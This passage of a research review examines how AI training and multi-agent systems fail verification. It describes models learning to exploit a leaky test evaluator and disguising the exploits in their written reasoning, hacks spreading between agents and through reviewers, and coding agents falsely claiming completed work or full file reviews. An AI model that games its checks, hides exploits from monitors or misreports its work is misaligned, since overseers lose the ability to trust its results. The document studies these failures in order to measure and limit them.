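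Agreement is therefore another proxy subject to Goodhart's law, and a theorem by Liu and colleagues shows how the distance from the original model matters. Suppose a proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the original policy, and training raises the average proxy reward by g. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

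where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the original. With r = 0.6 and g = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.2 when χ² is 1.25. When χ² is 2, the same gain in the proxy is compatible with a loss of 0.2. The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the new policy does nothing the original never did. A majority vote changes as the model does, so the calculation illustrates the risk but does not bound it here.

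Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked, using known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, to find the peak. The second was to train on fixed majority answers from the original model, which made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse long enough for accuracy to reach about the same level as training on the whole set with checked answers. Choosing the easy problems did not require known answers, because selecting problems with a large majority worked almost as well as selecting problems the model often solved.

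Keeping the answers fixed helped here, but keeping the confidence scorer fixed let the model exploit it. A stored answer stays the same whatever the model writes, while a fixed scorer still scores any new text, including padding.

### When wrong labels cancel out

A wrong majority matters less than the example with 32 answers might suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that training applies the sum of the changes from many questions to one shared set of parameters. In typical batches, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in its answer. A wrong label does lasting harm only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

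The reason is how such changes add up. If 100 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about ten times the size of one error. If they all point the same way, it is 100 times the size. Wilson and colleagues express the sideways error in a majority-vote update, relative to the size of the update from checked answers, as R, where

R² = ε (sₑ²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

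Here B is the number of questions, ε is the fraction with wrong labels, and sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a correct change. ρₑ is the average alignment between errors, and ρ_g is the average alignment between correct changes. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors and correct changes have the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R falls from 0.22 for 256 questions to 0.06 for 4,096. If ρₑ is 0.045, R falls only from 0.47 to 0.45.

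Wilson and colleagues compared majority-vote updates with checked updates on five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for the limited number of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction within measurement error. For Qwen3-4B-Base, errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned than correct changes. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in that model's first batch, but the majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

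The pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random left the direction of the update intact, although in theory a 30% rate shrinks the update to 40% of its original length. Flipping the same number of labels according to response length, with the same rule for every question, destroyed the direction. Rewards that favoured the same kind of response on every question, such as confident ones, did measurably worse than majority voting. This may help explain why self-certainty seems more fragile than agreement.

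This result also explains how training on agreement can exceed the 60% limit in the earlier example, since what a model learns from one question can correct its answer to another. But it does not rule out a later collapse. A model that gives one answer to every question makes the kind of shared error that larger batches cannot remove. The error measurements for Qwen3-4B-Base stop at step 20, after 5,120 questions, which is before the 6,400 to 9,600 at which Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per step, well below the 37 to 50 at which the common direction began to dominate in Qwen3-4B-Base. Smaller batches may have made their training less stable, though the models differ. Wilson and colleagues themselves found that training on checked answers gave better final results.

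### Tests that a program can manipulate

An outside check prevents these failures only if the model cannot control the check's result. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University trained models on a check whose result the models could control. They used four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained the models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming tasks and held out another 163 for testing.

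The study used two evaluators. The leaky one ran ordinary software tests where submitted files could interfere with how the tests ran, compared results or reported outcomes. The strict one ran the solution in isolation on the same test inputs and did its own comparison of the output, which blocked the three known exploits. Only the leaky evaluator affected the reward. Passing it earned 4 points if the response also contained a complete reasoning section, and correct formatting earned up to 1 more.

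Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if its code contained a known exploit, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. They checked 400 of these by hand and found no false positives.

The experiments made the models aware of the exploits in two ways. In one, the prompt described the exploits. The leaky pass rate rose for all four models while the strict rate stayed near zero, and telling the models not to use the exploits only delayed and reduced their use. In the other, the models first trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the exploits and described such behaviour as misaligned. The prompt during reward training did not mention the exploits, but the two pass rates still diverged for every model.

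Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed every hack. According to Claude-Opus-4.8's labels, after training on the documents, both Qwen models hid or disguised the exploit in about 30% of confirmed hacks, and the other two models did so in nearly all of theirs.

### Spread to other agents

Hu and colleagues then used the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B as sources and tested whether 14 other models, the targets, would copy them. Each target saw three, five or ten of a source's submissions, with a note that all had passed the automated grader, and then wrote its own solution to a different task. In a variant, targets whose first attempt failed could revise it up to eight times using test results.

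The table shows some of the results with ten examples, averaged over three runs. The first two columns of figures give the share of first submissions that were confirmed hacks. The last column gives the share of initially failed tasks on which the target produced at least one confirmed hack while revising.

| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source | Qwen source, revisions after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
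| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Small open-weight models could therefore influence much stronger ones. The Qwen source was more effective, probably because its exploit looked like reusable testing code, while the Gemma source's looked unrelated to the task. A low rate can mean a target is unwilling to use an exploit or unable to implement it. Even GPT-5.5, whose rate was 0.4%, adopted the strategy on about a quarter of the tasks it had first failed.

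The source needed both to read the documents and to go through reward training, because sources that had done only one of these spread almost no hacks. The experiment therefore shows that exploits can spread once a model has acquired them, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Exploits also spread through plans. When the Qwen source wrote plans for other models to implement, and revised them after failed tests, Llama-3.3-70B produced a confirmed hack on 40.9% of tasks, compared with none when the planner was clean.

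### The condition for amplification

In another experiment, each agent's passing submissions became examples for the next agent. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for a small share x of hacks to grow along such a chain. The share in the next agent's passing submissions is approximately 𝓡x, where

𝓡 = kθ₁/u₀.

The target sees k examples. θ₁ is the probability that it submits a confirmed hack after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ is the probability that it passes without a confirmed hack after seeing no hacked examples. Small shares grow if 𝓡 is above 1 and decline if it is below 1.

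Suppose a target sees five examples and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 5% of the time. If the target passes half its tasks without hacking, 𝓡 is 0.5, and the share of hacks falls from 2% to about 1%. If the tasks are harder and it passes only 10% without hacking, 𝓡 is 2.5, and the share rises from 2% to about 5%. Hacks spread more easily on harder tasks because fewer honest solutions reach the next agent.

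The theorem assumes that examples are selected at random, response probabilities are fixed and no hacking occurs without a hacked example. It also applies only when hacks are rare, so hacks that are already common might keep spreading even if 𝓡 is below 1.

For Gemini-3.1-Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated 𝓡 at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when comments in the hacked code justified the exploit, but below 1 when they did not. The share of hacks increased along these chains, and later agents added more frequent and more persuasive justifications. Hu and colleagues also tested mixing in solutions that had passed the strict evaluator. The theory predicted hacks would stop spreading once those solutions made up about 53% of candidate submissions. The hacks persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%.

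### Effects on routing and review

Agents that use exploits can also receive more work. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to assign each task to one of four programmers, using their past submissions and results from the leaky evaluator. Those results were only as reliable as the evaluator's tests. Several models chose the hacking programmer more often than a clean version of the same model, even when they saw no information about size or cost.

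A model that combined four candidate solutions into one sometimes kept the hack. When the source's submission passed and no honest submission did, Claude-Opus-4.7 delivered a confirmed hack in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma source, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so in 34.5% with the Qwen source. When an honest submission also passed, no model delivered a confirmed hack in more than 1% of cases.

Programmers that reviewed their own code produced fewer hacks, although most still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but most of these reviewers were more likely to accept a hack when told it had passed the leaky tests, which made them less useful as a second check.

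Even reviewers that let through few or no hacks rejected some correct solutions, which Hu and colleagues confirmed by inspecting submissions by hand. These mistakes can weaken the protection, because rejecting honest solutions removes the examples that dilute the hacks. If a reviewer accepts hacks with probability a_H and other passing submissions with probability a_N, the amplification factor becomes 𝓡 × a_H/a_N. With 𝓡 at 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 10% of hacks and 80% of other passing submissions lowers the factor to 0.43. If it accepts only 30% of other passing submissions, the factor is 1.13, and small shares of hacks would still grow.

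### What makes a result verified

Whether a result counts as verified depends first on who controls the check that produced it. When a majority vote is taken over a model's own answers, the model supplies every vote, even though the outcome looks like a measurement. Submitted code can likewise determine the leaky evaluator's result, though a pass looks even more like a measurement.

How much a check covers also matters. Comparing an answer with a reference can show that the final answer is right, but not that the reasoning is. The strict evaluator was also incomplete because it used test cases the models had seen. When the Qwen models trained on the synthetic documents passed it, they had mostly stored the expected outputs for those cases instead of solving the problem. These submissions did not count as confirmed hacks, so the reported hacking rates understate how often models passed without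 solving the task.

A second check can reveal a fault in the first, even if it covers only a random sample of the work. If a fifth of all passes were false, a strict check of 21 random passes would have less than a 1% chance of finding no false ones. But two checks are independent only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. The strict evaluator rejected code that interfered with the tests, which the leaky evaluator passed, but both passed code that stored the answers, because they used the same test cases. Detecting the stored answers would have required inputs that the models had not seen.

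## Observations of systems in use

Systems in use involve real money and real work, and their records can cover many years. But several things usually change at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a trend, and often nobody has checked whether a report was true. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers set the payoffs and usually know the right answers.

### Ratings in an online labour market

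Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied one of the longest records of a system in use, from a large online market where employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer can publicly rate the worker from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data: another labour market, home rentals, rentals of a durable asset, and local services.

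Either the work had improved or employers had lowered their standards. Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of employers' satisfaction to tell which had happened.

In April 2013, the platform began asking employers for private feedback that neither the worker nor other employers would see. About 15% said they probably or definitely would not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less. Of those who said they definitely would not, 28% gave at least four stars in public. For about ten months from June 2014, the platform collected private feedback as a score from 0 to 10. Average private scores fell over that period, while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly.

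Written comments cover a longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter to predict each comment's rating. For comments from early 2016, the model predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but employers gave an average of 4.86. The average employers gave had risen by 0.90 stars from 3.96, and lower standards would account for 0.61 of that rise, or about 68%. With a model trained on later comments, the estimated share was 57%.

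They also compared 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The 2015 sentences came with ratings that were 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the total rise between those years. In a later version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) report that work described as "terrible" received an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

Filippas and colleagues regard the estimates from comments as lower bounds, because the comments may have become kinder too. But the estimates could also be too high, because a model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to stay close to the average it learned, so some real improvement could be missed and counted as inflation. Their tests found no evidence of bias from changes in who was rating or what they wrote. The estimated share of the increase due to inflation has varied between versions of the study. Filippas, Horton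 and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, put it at 35–45% or more, while Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) attribute "much of" the increase to inflation. The private scores, which don't depend on a model of language, also support the conclusion that standards fell, but they cover only ten months.

### Why employers gave higher ratings

The platform withheld each side's rating until both had rated or the time limit had passed, so a worker could not retaliate for a bad rating by giving one in return. Employers might still have hesitated to give bad ratings because they expected complaints or did not want to harm a worker's prospects.

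In March 2015 the platform began publishing each worker's average private score, which helps separate these motives. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers could not normally identify who had given which. Private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. Because employers had little reason to fear retaliation, the rise suggests that they were reluctant to harm workers. The platform changed all workers' profiles at once, so other events could have contributed, but the steady tone of the comments makes better work an unlikely explanation.

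In a model by Filippas and colleagues, an employer honestly reports bad work only if the benefit of telling the truth, b, exceeds cΔw, where Δw is the worker's loss of future pay and c is the fraction of that loss that the employer feels. They argue that bad ratings become more damaging as they become rarer, which pushes ratings up further.

Their model doesn't produce this spiral. Suppose good workers succeed on 90% of tasks and poor ones on 40%, both kinds are equally common, and pay equals the expected success rate. If all employers report honestly, a good rating implies a 75% chance of success and a bad one 47%. If almost no employer reports bad work, a good rating implies only 65%, while a bad one still implies 47%. The loss from a bad rating therefore shrinks from 27 percentage points to 18 as ratings inflate. The spiral may still occur on a five-star scale, where four stars can change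 from praise to criticism, but a model with only two ratings cannot show it.

Inflated ratings can retain some information. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) found that workers' reputations correlated only weakly with their task scores, at 0.25 on Upwork, a freelancing site, and 0.21 on TopCoder, a programming site. Nearly all the Upwork workers had high reputations, which would weaken the correlation even if ratings were accurate. Choosing workers rated at least 4.5 still gave better results than choosing at random.

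### Would software agents inflate ratings?

A software agent that rates others need not fear complaints or feel sympathy. It could apply the same standard for years if its model and instructions stayed the same. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings inflate less when people rate something less personal, such as a product, and people might see software agents as similarly impersonal.

But agents could inflate ratings for other reasons. A language model might learn to rate generously from human reviews or from training that rewards agreeable responses. An agent might also benefit when the agents it praises do well, as the learner did in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments. People supplied the ratings in the five marketplaces, so those records provide no evidence of how likely any of this is.

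### A coordinating agent that announced its own fixes

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents contribute to a shared collection of solved problems. A coordinating agent repairs the platform's code and announces the fixes to the other agents. It made 179 relevant announcements between 31 August and 12 October 2026, and claimed fixes in 28 of them. The claimed fixes covered 18 distinct items, ten of which were changes to specific code files.

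Lei and Lei searched the code for the ten claimed changes. They confirmed six at the stated place and eight in total across the code they searched. Ten claims are too few to estimate a rate, since the 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%.

The four failures are also weak evidence of false claims. In two cases, the change was in a different file from the one the agent named, and Lei and Lei could not tell whether the agent had edited the wrong file or named the wrong one. In the third, the change was in a file with the right name, but in a folder they had not searched. They could not reproduce the fourth failure, and now report finding the relevant code in a file with the name the agent gave. All ten changes therefore appear to exist, though Lei and Lei did not run the code to see whether the fixes worked.

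Another test checked whether the named file was last modified at or after the time of the announcement. Seven claims passed. A true claim would fail if the agent fixed the file before announcing the fix and nobody edited the file again later, so a failure is not a sign of dishonesty.

Lei and Lei also operated the coordinating agent and did all the checking. They say that two of their other agents run on language models, but describe the coordinating agent only as a system announcer operated by the human author. It is therefore unclear whether a language model made these claims. The study illustrates how to check an agent's announcements, but provides little evidence about how often agents make false ones.

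### False completion claims by coding agents

Larger studies have checked coding agents' reports about their work. Three of these studies use sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined SWE-chat with another collection and used a language model to find episodes where a developer objected to an agent's behaviour. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each and compared its claims with the record of the agent's actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its authors' own work. A language model judged each session, and a second model challenged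 its verdicts of severe misbehaviour.

In a controlled test for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files using commercial coding tools, then checked the logs to see which files the models had opened.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work, among episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% of 16,118 episodes |
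| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 162 of 435 reports (37.2%) |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions with severe overselling of success | 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims to have reviewed every file | 409 of 1,140 runs (35.9%) |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with no false claim but no disclosure | 213 of 1,140 runs (18.7%) |

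The 37.2% and 1.8% figures both describe SWE-chat, but they are based on very different thresholds. For the 37.2%, Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the agent's evidence, even if it happened to be true. The 1.8% covers only severe cases, which had to be blatant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. Long reports also have more opportunities for error. Yang and colleagues' published accuracy figures for their detector imply that about a fifth of individual claims were false or unsupported.

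Tang and colleagues measured the share of developers' objections that concerned misreporting, rather than the share of sessions in which it occurred, so their figure leaves out false reports that developers never noticed or corrected without comment. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections of all kinds became less frequent, so misreporting may not have become more common. The growth was also not statistically significant when the researchers analysed editor-based and command-line tools separately.

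Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% described real work but overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository, so they never reached the developer's pull request. A learner given only the test results would have counted this as a success. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with such a problem.

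Smyth and colleagues knew which files each agent had opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs and disclosed this in only 152 of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The ranking of models depended on whether silence counted as misreporting. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review least often, in 8% of its runs, but it didn't mention the unopened files in another 54%. A platform that penalised only false statements would therefore give agents a reason to say less.

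Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark where coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, their true error rate could still be as high as 13%. A learner that can check only a few reports could start with those that claim success, at least until agents have something to gain from understating their work.

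Automated checking can help when a learner has the agent's action record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the record and a list of common kinds of misreporting. The model found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The method relies on records that the agent cannot alter.

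None of these studies varied what an agent gained from its report, so they cannot separate miscalibration from strategic misreporting. The developers in SWE-chat had agreed to publish their sessions, so their experience may differ from that of developers working on companies' private code.

### Measurements by AI companies

AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their models in documents called system cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

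Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate in an OpenAI chart of such behaviours was 0.251% of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work. This rate is not specific to false completion claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* describes its internal traffic results as forecasts based on simulated deployment. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, which explains the method, says that making simulated tool results realistic is a central difficulty. The low rate therefore does not contradict the much higher rates in the other studies.

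### Agent directories

An agent directory describes what each agent can do, so that a learner can find candidates for a task. The earlier experiments on tool descriptions show that developers who write their own descriptions could benefit from exaggerating, but they don't measure how many developers do so. Studies of coding agents' reports don't measure this either, because they check claims about particular pieces of work rather than general ability.

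To measure accuracy, researchers could choose listings at random and give each agent tasks that its description covers. A sample of 200 listings would give the share that fail to within seven percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing only popular agents would miss those like agent C in the first section, whose modest descriptions keep them from getting work. Researchers would also need to identify listings that share an operator, since Lei and Lei report that some operators on AITRAP run several accounts.
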